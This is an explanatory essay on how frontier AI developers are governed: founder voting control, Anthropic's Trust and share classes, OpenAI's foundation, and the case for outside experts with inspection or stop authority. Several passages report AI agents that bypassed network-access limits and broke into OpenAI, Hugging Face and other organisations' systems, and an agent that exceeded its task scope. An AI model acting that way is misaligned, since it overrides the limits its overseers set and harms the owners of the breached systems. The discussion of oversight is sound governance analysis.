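# Outside Experts and Founder Control in the Governance of AI Developers

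## Which decisions are at issue, and how can outsiders take part in them?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a few companies do this, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceX's AI arm). People inside these companies decide when to train a new model, who may use it, and whether to hold it back when test results are worrying. California and the European Union now require large developers to document how they manage severe risks, but the companies still largely make the decisions themselves.

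The founders of several developers have what is called founder control, meaning they can decide shareholder votes or, in practice, overrule everyone else in the company. Outside experts, meaning people with relevant knowledge who neither work for the developer nor depend on it for income, usually have no formal power over its decisions. Whether they should have some is a separate question from how founder control affects safety, but both raise the practical question of who can refuse a chief executive who wants to go ahead with a decision.

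### The parts of a company

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The directors oversee the business and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive (Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Sam Altman at OpenAI) runs the company day to day and knows far more about it than most directors. Boards often hand detailed work to committees of a few members. An independent director is one who has no job at the company and no significant business tie to it.

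In the simplest arrangement each share carries one vote, but with dual-class shares some carry more votes than others. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. Since shareholders elect the board, such a founder can usually replace directors who disagree. Anthropic has an unusual variant in which a company of its seven co-founders, the Founder LLC, holds one share with 50.1% of the general vote, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the directors.

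Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. That form gives directors a legal reason to put safety ahead of profit in a particular case, but it does not give outsiders a board seat or a vote.

### The decisions, in the order they arise

The earliest decision is whether to start a large training run. Companies commit the money for computing power well in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a press estimate that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Executives generally decide whether to approve a run. A developer's safety framework is its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. Under Anthropic's framework, the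 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development plans that follow from it.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the outcome. Most of the duties apply before deployment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, but only for models that reach "Critical", the higher of two capability thresholds. At both companies, researchers decide many smaller matters, such as which training environments to filter and which evaluations to run.

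The next decisions concern use inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The most capable systems are used internally first, and Stix and colleagues expect that some will never be released. The reasons are largely economic. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, a developer's scarcest staff, helps the company build the next model sooner, and a company that is ahead may prefer to hide its best system from competitors. Stix and colleagues worry in particular that staff will unknowingly let a model with covert, misaligned goals help build its successors, and that a company will accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing.

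An April 2025 paper found that governance of developers' internal use of their models appeared to be absent, and proposed that each developer set up a dedicated board to supervise it. That finding is now partly out of date. Anthropic covers some internal models in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, including any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It has also committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, extends its risk process to internal use "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. Anthropic's 30 days start only when it makes its determination about a model already in use, so staff may have been working with the model for weeks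 before outsiders learn of the risk.

Release is the decision that the public sees. At OpenAI, it goes from the advisory group to leadership, and the board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and after approval they share their Risk Reports and decisions with the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the argument for going ahead leans heavily on marginal risk, the claim that a model adds little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these reports let the company signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even while it proceeds.

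By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it is often too late for outsiders to object effectively. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want companies to keep records of the earlier ones that made it inevitable. By then the company has spent the money, its staff may already rely on the model, and someone could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who objects is asking the company to forgo the return on its investment. A company can still decide against release. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was holding back a model because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. But a company that withholds a model still has it and can keep using it.

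Incidents can require decisions at any stage, often well before a model's release. From May to July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing internally bypassed limits on their network access and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The first decision about an incident therefore tends to fall to whoever is reading the logs, who must judge whether unusual activity matters. Under OpenAI's governance framework, response teams then investigate and contain the problem, and the company works out whether the law requires it to report. Outsiders generally hear of an incident after the company has classified it. Anthropic searched about 141,000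 of its evaluation transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Developers also decide when to change the safety framework itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Version 3.0 dropped an earlier commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the right to request external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. An expert who has a say over releases but not over amendments may find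 that the standard has changed from one model to the next.

A pause can interrupt any of these stages. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security in its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. The same month it halted some activities involving Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training, and noted that some in the industry attributed both pauses to an open letter signed by the companies' employees.

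Both companies have also described when they would slow or stop development, but each decides for itself whether those conditions are met. OpenAI commits to responding to unacceptable safety risks, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. These decisions fall largely to the executives who would bear the commercial cost of a pause.

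### Degrees of outside involvement

Outsiders can take part in any of these decisions. The table below lists the ways they can do so, from least power to most. The order is only a guide, since a respected critic who publishes may achieve more than a director who never dissents.

| Step | What the outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Give an opinion before the decision | OpenAI takes feedback from academics and independent specialists, "where appropriate", when it identifies risks |
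| Inspecting | Examine models, records and working practices | An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to staff, internal systems and unreleased models |
| Publishing findings | Tell the public what the inspection turned up | External reviewers of a Risk Report may publish their disagreements with Anthropic, so long as they reveal nothing confidential |
| Receiving a written answer | Get the company's reasons for going ahead | Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies answer warnings in writing and record who overrode them |
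| Sitting on the deciding body | Vote on the decision | An independent director votes when Anthropic's board considers a change to its safety framework |
| Appointing or removing those who decide | Choose and dismiss directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's board |
| Holding stop authority | Halt or delay training, internal use or release | In banking, a supervisor can freeze a product against the management's wishes |

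Outsiders can advise a company, inspect it or hold authority over its decisions, and the debate often conflates these roles. An adviser may see only what the company chooses to show. An inspector can have full access but no power to change the outcome, while a director with a vote may lack the information to use it well.

The discussion of embedded evaluators shows how easily inspection is confused with authority. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank does not pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally block a dividend or freeze a product. An evaluator with a desk and the right to publish has none of these powers. The reply is right about authority, but the case for inspection still stands, because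 Amodei's stated aim is to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, and a person with the power to stop a training run would need the same access to use that power sensibly.

As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything. They propose a contract that would let an independent supervisor halt any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should be able to stop, or at least deter, developers from deploying models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The proposed contract would apply earlier than a power over deployment alone, because the supervisor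 could also stop a training run before it starts.

### Autumn 2026

The question became urgent when the heads of the companies began to say publicly that development was moving too fast. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, had already signed the open letter, which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and proposes that legislation include them. Anthropic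 was meanwhile preparing to list its shares, with a target valuation of $2 trillion according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, in which one analyst remarked that investors would be paying partly for the company's credibility on safety. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, given that the company calling for restraint was also ahead of its competitors. Public shareholders will have a large financial interest in how Anthropic answers that question, but little power over the answer while the founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote.

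## Why should outsiders have a part in these decisions, and why not?

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators examine their work. Four arguments for outside involvement are common, and they do not all support giving outsiders the same role.

| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A developer's staff gain when the company goes ahead. People who gain from a decision tend to underrate the reasons against it. | Someone who does not gain should take part in the decision. |
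| People who share training, data and a social circle make the same mistakes. A developer's staff have much of this in common. | Someone with a different background should check their work. |
| Developers ask the public to trust their safety claims. The evidence is confidential, and interpreting it takes expertise. | An independent expert should see the evidence and report on it. |
| People should have a say in decisions that put them at serious risk. The public bears much of the risk from frontier AI and has no say in what developers do. | The public should have a say. |

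### Insiders gain from proceeding

A developer that slows down to make a model safer falls behind its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 who is responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI, and who is exposed to them. The experts gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but judged users and the wider public the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, meaning that those who control a risk do not bear all of the harm it could cause.

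Staff may feel the same pull, since a release or a rise in the company's market value can reward everyone who works there. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. The people whose job is to warn the board may also owe their positions to the chief executive. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) pointed out that OpenAI's leadership appointed the company's Safety Advisory Group, which the board relied on to learn of risks, and that the company's framework did not protect the group's members from removal.

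Yet many insiders want to slow down. By late July 2026, the employees' open letter had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). These people do not seem to underrate the risks. But they turned to the government, which suggests they doubted their own companies would slow down alone.

The argument therefore works better as a claim about pressure on the company than as one about the greed of its staff. Someone at the company who thinks the whole industry should slow down may still approve a release, because a competitor will release a similar model anyway. Outsiders feel less of that pressure, but they have interests of their own. An evaluation firm wants to be invited back, and an academic may want access to data.

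### People who share a background share blind spots

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that outside evaluators are far more numerous and varied than the people a developer employs or hires. It adds that developers often come from very different groups and places than the people AI harms most. Outside evaluators also bring specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

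People who work outside a company do not necessarily think differently from its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move from AI companies to auditing or from auditing to AI companies. A former employee of one developer who now evaluates another may well have read the same papers and trust the same benchmarks as the staff under review.

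A reviewer from further outside the AI field would probably make different mistakes, but would also know less about the models. Homewood and colleagues compare the kinds of firm that could review whether a developer follows its safety framework. They rate the big accounting firms high on risk management and low on AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research score high on AI expertise but have no record of compliance reviews. They suggest hiring one firm of each kind, though this would make the contract more complicated.

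### An illustrative example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's staff miss 20% of serious flaws. If an outsider whose errors are independent of theirs misses 30% of those, 6% of all serious flaws go undetected. If the outsider instead relies on the staff's own data and tests, and misses 80% of the flaws they missed, 16% go undetected.

Those figures assume that the company acts on every warning. If it acts on only half of them, 13 of every 100 serious flaws get through with the independent outsider, because the staff miss 20, the outsider catches 14 of those, and the company acts on 7. With the outsider who shares the staff's tests, 18 get through.

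| Share of the outsider's warnings that the company heeds | Flaws remaining, independent outsider | Flaws remaining, outsider who shares the staff's data and tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 16% |
| Half | 13% | 18% |
| None | 20% | 20% |

In general, if the staff miss a share *m* of serious flaws, the outsider misses a share *q* of those, and the company heeds a share *h* of the outsider's warnings, then the share of serious flaws that remains is *m* × [1 − *h* × (1 − *q*)]. An outsider who catches flaws the staff miss therefore does no good if the company ignores the warnings, and heeding the outsider helps little if the outsider misses mostly the same flaws as the staff. An outsider who shares the staff's tests cannot bring the remaining share below 16%, even if the company heeds every warning. An independent outsider can bring it to the same level at a company that heeds only about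 29% of warnings.

Companies often decide both whether to consult outside experts and how much weight to give their opinions. Under the OpenAI rules quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion, which it then reviews as one part of the evidence.

### The public cannot check confidential claims

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of a developer's safety and security work should stay secret, so publishing more cannot solve the problem by itself. Public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Investors similarly cannot check a company's accounts themselves, so they rely on an auditor who can inspect the company's records. Brundage and colleagues want similar audits for AI developers, and warn that companies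 "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries.

People inside the company, including directors, senior managers and staff on other projects, may also not know whether it is following its own safety framework, Homewood and colleagues note. They add that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with management. Rival developers could also learn from a published review that the company is keeping its promises, which might reduce the pressure to rush.

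This is a persuasive case for inspection and publication, and Anthropic has largely accepted it. The company proposes that the law require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developers' evaluations and risk reports. But needing someone to check a company's claims is not in itself a reason to let that person decide what the company does next.

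Inspection also has limits. A reviewer can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but the tests may predict a model's behaviour poorly. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. The company's promises may also be weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised developers' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. Because a company can comply fully with a weak framework, Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews of compliance from reviews of whether the framework is adequate.

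### Those who bear the risk have no voice

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. For 18 of the risks, they also put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. These figures are averages of expert belief, not measured frequencies, but even much lower figures would give the public a strong claim to a say in these decisions.

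The argument for giving outsiders a say does not show that those outsiders should be experts. An AI safety researcher has no mandate from the public and may care much more about catastrophic risks than about jobs or privacy. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, warns that the experts who advise policymakers often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate AI. Expert advice can help citizens and their representatives understand a decision, but it cannot replace their consent.

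Public opinion also seems to favour government over expert panels. In the survey experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents preferred government to private authority over AI, and even those with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred it. Older evidence is less consistent. In a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, cited in *Lost in Translation* (2025), respondents preferred AI companies to do the regulating, although only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

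Some proposals try to combine expertise with representation. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose that AI companies answer to independent bodies whose members come from many countries and cultures, and whose decisions are binding on some matters. Both sit on such a body, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Diverse membership would bring in more perspectives, but unelected members would still lack a public mandate. Legislation or a regulator answerable to elected politicians is a more direct way to give the public a voice.

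### Knowledge, secrecy and delay

The people who build a model usually know more about it than anyone who comes in to review it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued for independent verification but conceded that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also worries that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He still wants mandatory third-party testing, now that the risks have become clearer.

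Developers cause part of this gap in knowledge by withholding records, and a developer that does so can hardly fault reviewers for not having read them. Expertise also depends on the subject. A biologist may understand the danger of a model's advice on pathogens better than the engineers who trained it. A newcomer's ignorance of the company's work is a good reason not to give them the deciding vote, but a weaker reason to exclude them altogether.

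Outsiders given access may leak secrets or weaken security. In October 2026 Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that companies feared evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. The risk is hard to estimate without knowing how many outsiders had access over those years. The stakes could be greater for an AI developer, since a thief who obtained the weights would have the model itself.

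Other industries handle this danger with ordinary precautions. Companies can vet reviewers, log every file they open, give each one access only to what the task requires, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A review may also find security holes before an attacker does. However, precautions can also hinder a review. Reuters described plans to have company employees observe embedded teams, which could discourage staff from speaking frankly. It also reported that what a company regards as a trade secret can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk.

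Outside review takes time, too. Managers must negotiate its terms, lawyers must check documents, and staff must sit for interviews. Caputo acknowledges that independent safety bodies inside a company would add friction and use resources that could otherwise go towards the benefits of AI. Defenders of founder control similarly worry that a founder who must satisfy too many people cannot act quickly on a long-term plan.

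The delay matters more for some decisions than for others. A yearly review of a company's practices need not delay anything, and Homewood and colleagues suggest delaying only certain actions, and only until the company complies in key areas. During a security breach, staff should be able to shut a system down without waiting for an outsider's approval. A large training run or a major release may be worth delaying for some weeks, since a company cannot easily undo either. Delay unfairly disadvantages a developer that accepts review while its competitors do not, which is a reason to make review a legal requirement for all of them.

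### Who answers for a mistake?

If an outsider has approved a release that goes wrong, the company can point to the approval, and the outsider can reply that the company made the decision. Staff may also become less careful. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warned in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's work. In the illustrative figures above, where the outsider shares the staff's tests and the company heeds every warning, the benefit of outside review disappears once the staff's own miss rate rises from 20% to 25%. With an independent outsider, the staff's miss rate would have to reach about 67%.

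Written answers to warnings, like those Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would limit the problem by showing who made the decision. An outsider with the power to halt something should also answer for using it badly. Accountability inside the companies is not especially clear now either, given the Future of Life Institute's complaint about decision authority. A written procedure for outside review might force a developer to settle who is in charge.

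### Undeserved credit

An outsider's presence can make a company look safer than it is. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discuss "ethics washing", the use of ethical principles mainly for public relations. Homewood and colleagues write that reviews can create a false sense of security if they wrongly find a company compliant. They add that auditors have a reason to be lenient with large clients whose business they want to keep.

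This worry arose in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the assessors had limited access, that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of their teams, and that it could choose which staff they spoke to. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its objections rest largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors had announced themselves. The word "independent" alone would give readers a more favourable impression than those terms justify.

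The usual reply is that a restricted review is better than none, and that people can discount the result if the restrictions are published. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an auditor's finding depends on the company's own statements. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and they do not yet have the means to reach it. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions.

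Disclosure helps only if people read it, and a company's announcement will usually reach more people than a list of conditions. Some forms of review are too limited to deserve any credit. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer examines only the company's own account of its governance, the company announces that a review took place, and no finding delays anything. The company gets publicity while the public learns almost nothing. An outside expert offered such terms might do more good by refusing them publicly.

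### Who picks the experts?

Experts disagree about AI, so whoever picks them can considerably influence the answer. A chief executive who wants to release a model and a campaigner who wants to stop it can probably each find a qualified person who agrees with them. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to name the three risks that worried them most, even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Brandt and Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that 350 foreign-policy experts disagreed on almost everything about the future of AI, but agreed that no one is prepared to govern what may be coming.

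Disagreement among experts matters less when the question is narrow. Two experts with opposite views on the future of AI can still agree that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. They are less likely to agree on whether a 2% chance of serious harm is acceptable, which is partly a question of values, where technical expertise gives no special authority. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings of extreme vulnerability but only 14% of the moderate ones. If reviews of models follow a similar pattern, the choice of expert will matter most in borderline cases.

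A company can reduce its influence on a review by letting someone else appoint the reviewers, or by including people known to disagree and publishing their dissents. An outsider who chooses the reviewers will have opinions too, but the company should not be the only one to choose, since it has the largest financial interest in the result.

### Surveys of expert opinion

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of experts from AI developers, universities and civil society. Of the 92 invited, 51 replied. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On third-party audits of models, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed, and the average score was 1.8. Average support was lower for a board committee to oversee risk (1.4) and for third-party audits of a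 company's governance (1.3).

The 98% is less striking than it looks, because the statements on the list averaged 85% agreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect the abstract wording raised agreement, and acknowledge that their selection probably favoured people they already knew. Someone who agrees that audits should happen may still object to letting an auditor block a release.

The survey is a small test of the claim that insiders lean towards proceeding. Respondents from AI developers supported the 50 practices more strongly overall (1.54) than those from universities (1.16) or civil society (1.36). But they gave less support than others did to pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else) and to notifying a government before deployment (0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society). The sample was small and neither of these two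 differences was statistically significant, but they are consistent with insiders welcoming safety procedures while being less keen on those that constrain the company.

A later survey asked 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks about 27 measures for reducing the risks of AI. Third-party audits before deployment were among the three measures that stood out. The audits received agreement ratings above 60% in all four areas of risk and appeared in more than 40% of the experts' preferred combinations of measures.

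The 2023 figures still appear to be the most direct evidence of what experts think about board oversight, but they predate most of the events that have since tested it. In a much larger 2026 study, Saeri and colleagues asked a panel who should be responsible for reducing risks. The panel named developers and governments together, which leaves open whether a private auditor, a public agency or a company's own directors should do the checking.

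## Who holds legal control of the leading AI developers?

A board of directors can restrain a chief executive only if the chief executive cannot easily replace it. That depends on who elects the directors, which varies widely among the leading AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg casts most of the votes at Meta, while no shareholder has close to a majority at Microsoft. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, and the seven founders can win almost any other vote if enough of them agree.

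| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who wins a contested shareholder vote | When special rights end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders, including the Founder LLC, elect three | The board | The Founder LLC, if a majority of its members agree | After a transition of 450 days, once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days |
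| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The operating company's board, whose members the Foundation can replace | No single shareholder, and shareholders do not choose the directors | No set date |
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority | Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, if they agree | No set date, but shares generally lose their extra votes when a founder sells them |
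| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has a majority | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg | No set date, but shares generally lose their extra votes when Zuckerberg sells them |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Shareholders; Elon Musk has control | In practice nobody, against Musk's will | Musk | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | The board | Whichever side persuades more shareholders | There are none |

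### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta has two classes of shares. Those sold to the public carry one vote each, and the others carry ten. Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chief executive and board chair, owns nearly all the ten-vote shares. In recent years he has owned between 13% and 14% of the company and held about 61% of the votes.

If a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and all other shares have one vote, the founder has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. This is a majority when *s* is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg could therefore sell roughly a third of his shares, but not most of them, and keep his majority.

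Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then vote them out, and their successors could reappoint him. Even an independent director needs his support to stay on the board.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no vote per share. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes, but neither has a majority alone. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could not keep his job for long against the founders' wishes. Founder control can therefore act as a check on the chief executive at Alphabet, unlike at Meta, where the founder is the chief executive.

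Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet and has no public shareholders of its own. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. An investor who objects to a DeepMind release can only vote on the directors of Alphabet as a whole, which earns most of its revenue from advertising.

xAI is in a similar position within SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 and later listed its own shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report from September 2026, contrasted SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power with Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread it among several executives. Musk is also SpaceX's chief executive, so a director who wanted to hold back an xAI model against his wishes would face much the same difficulty as a director at Meta.

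### Microsoft

Every Microsoft share carries one vote, and shareholders elect the whole board every year. The largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the shares. Bill Gates, the surviving co-founder, left the board in 2020 and owns only a small part of the company. If the directors dismissed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, he could not reverse the decision with his own votes.

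This makes Microsoft a useful comparison, but not a model of safety governance. It is an ordinary corporation with no safety mission in its charter, and its directors answer to investors who mostly want a return. Removing founder control would make it easier for a cautious board to act, but it could also expose that board to pressure from shareholders who want faster growth, and it would not make other boards cautious.

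### OpenAI's foundation and operating company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has legal control of the operating company, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The restructuring needed the acceptance of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) lists what Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained in return:

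- Only the Foundation may appoint and remove the operating company's directors.
- The company must have the same mission as the Foundation and put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.
- The Foundation keeps its access to OpenAI's research, intellectual property and other resources.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The Foundation controls the board through its exclusive right to choose the directors, not through its shareholding. After the restructuring it owned about 26% of the company, and Microsoft owned about 27%. Altman has no block of votes like Zuckerberg's, so the operating company's board could dismiss him by an ordinary vote. If it refused, the Foundation could appoint directors who would.

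It therefore matters who controls the Foundation. It has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. When the restructuring was completed, nearly all of them, including Altman, also sat on the operating company's board. This overlap makes the Foundation unlikely to overrule the company. Its legal power would be a much more effective check if most of its directors had no seat on the company's board.

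The attorneys general are a further check on OpenAI, and Anthropic has no close equivalent. States supervise charities, so they can sue if a nonprofit gives up its mission or misuses its assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was ready to sue over the restructuring, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025). Bonta held back after OpenAI agreed to several terms, including a guarantee of the nonprofit board's independence and at least three weeks' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a major change in the company's structure or mission.

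Three weeks' notice would give Bonta's office time to seek a court order, but it would not give the office a veto. OpenAI also had bargaining power in the negotiations. It had spent months arguing that California's economy depended on it and that it might leave if Bonta blocked the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported that a call in which Altman told Bonta he wanted to stay was decisive. A large employer can influence a public official by threatening to leave, even if the official is legally independent of it.

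Some critics think that the people who guard a company's mission can have too much power. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper about OpenAI and Anthropic by Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. They warn of "Ben & Jerry's risk", the risk that such guardians harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. The term refers to the ice-cream maker, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring did not solve this problem.

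The warning applies to any body that can replace a company's directors without bearing the financial cost. For example, a foundation that dismissed a capable chief executive could drive staff to a less careful competitor. But founders and investors can misjudge safety too, so the warning is a better argument for choosing overseers carefully than for having none.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

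Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus (the document that tells investors about a company before they buy its shares). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out the five classes of shares.

| Class | Who owns it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share |
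| F | The Founder LLC, with a single share | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a single share | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Classes F, T and E carry no right to the company's profits or assets. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner transfers them to an unrelated buyer. Before the filing became public, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

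### The Trust elects four of seven directors

In 2023, Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the company's board had chosen the first five after a year-long search, and that trustees would elect their own successors for one-year terms. The trust is legally a "purpose trust". According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees pursue a stated purpose, which is unusual for a trust of this kind. They also receive advance notice of some board actions that could significantly affect the company.

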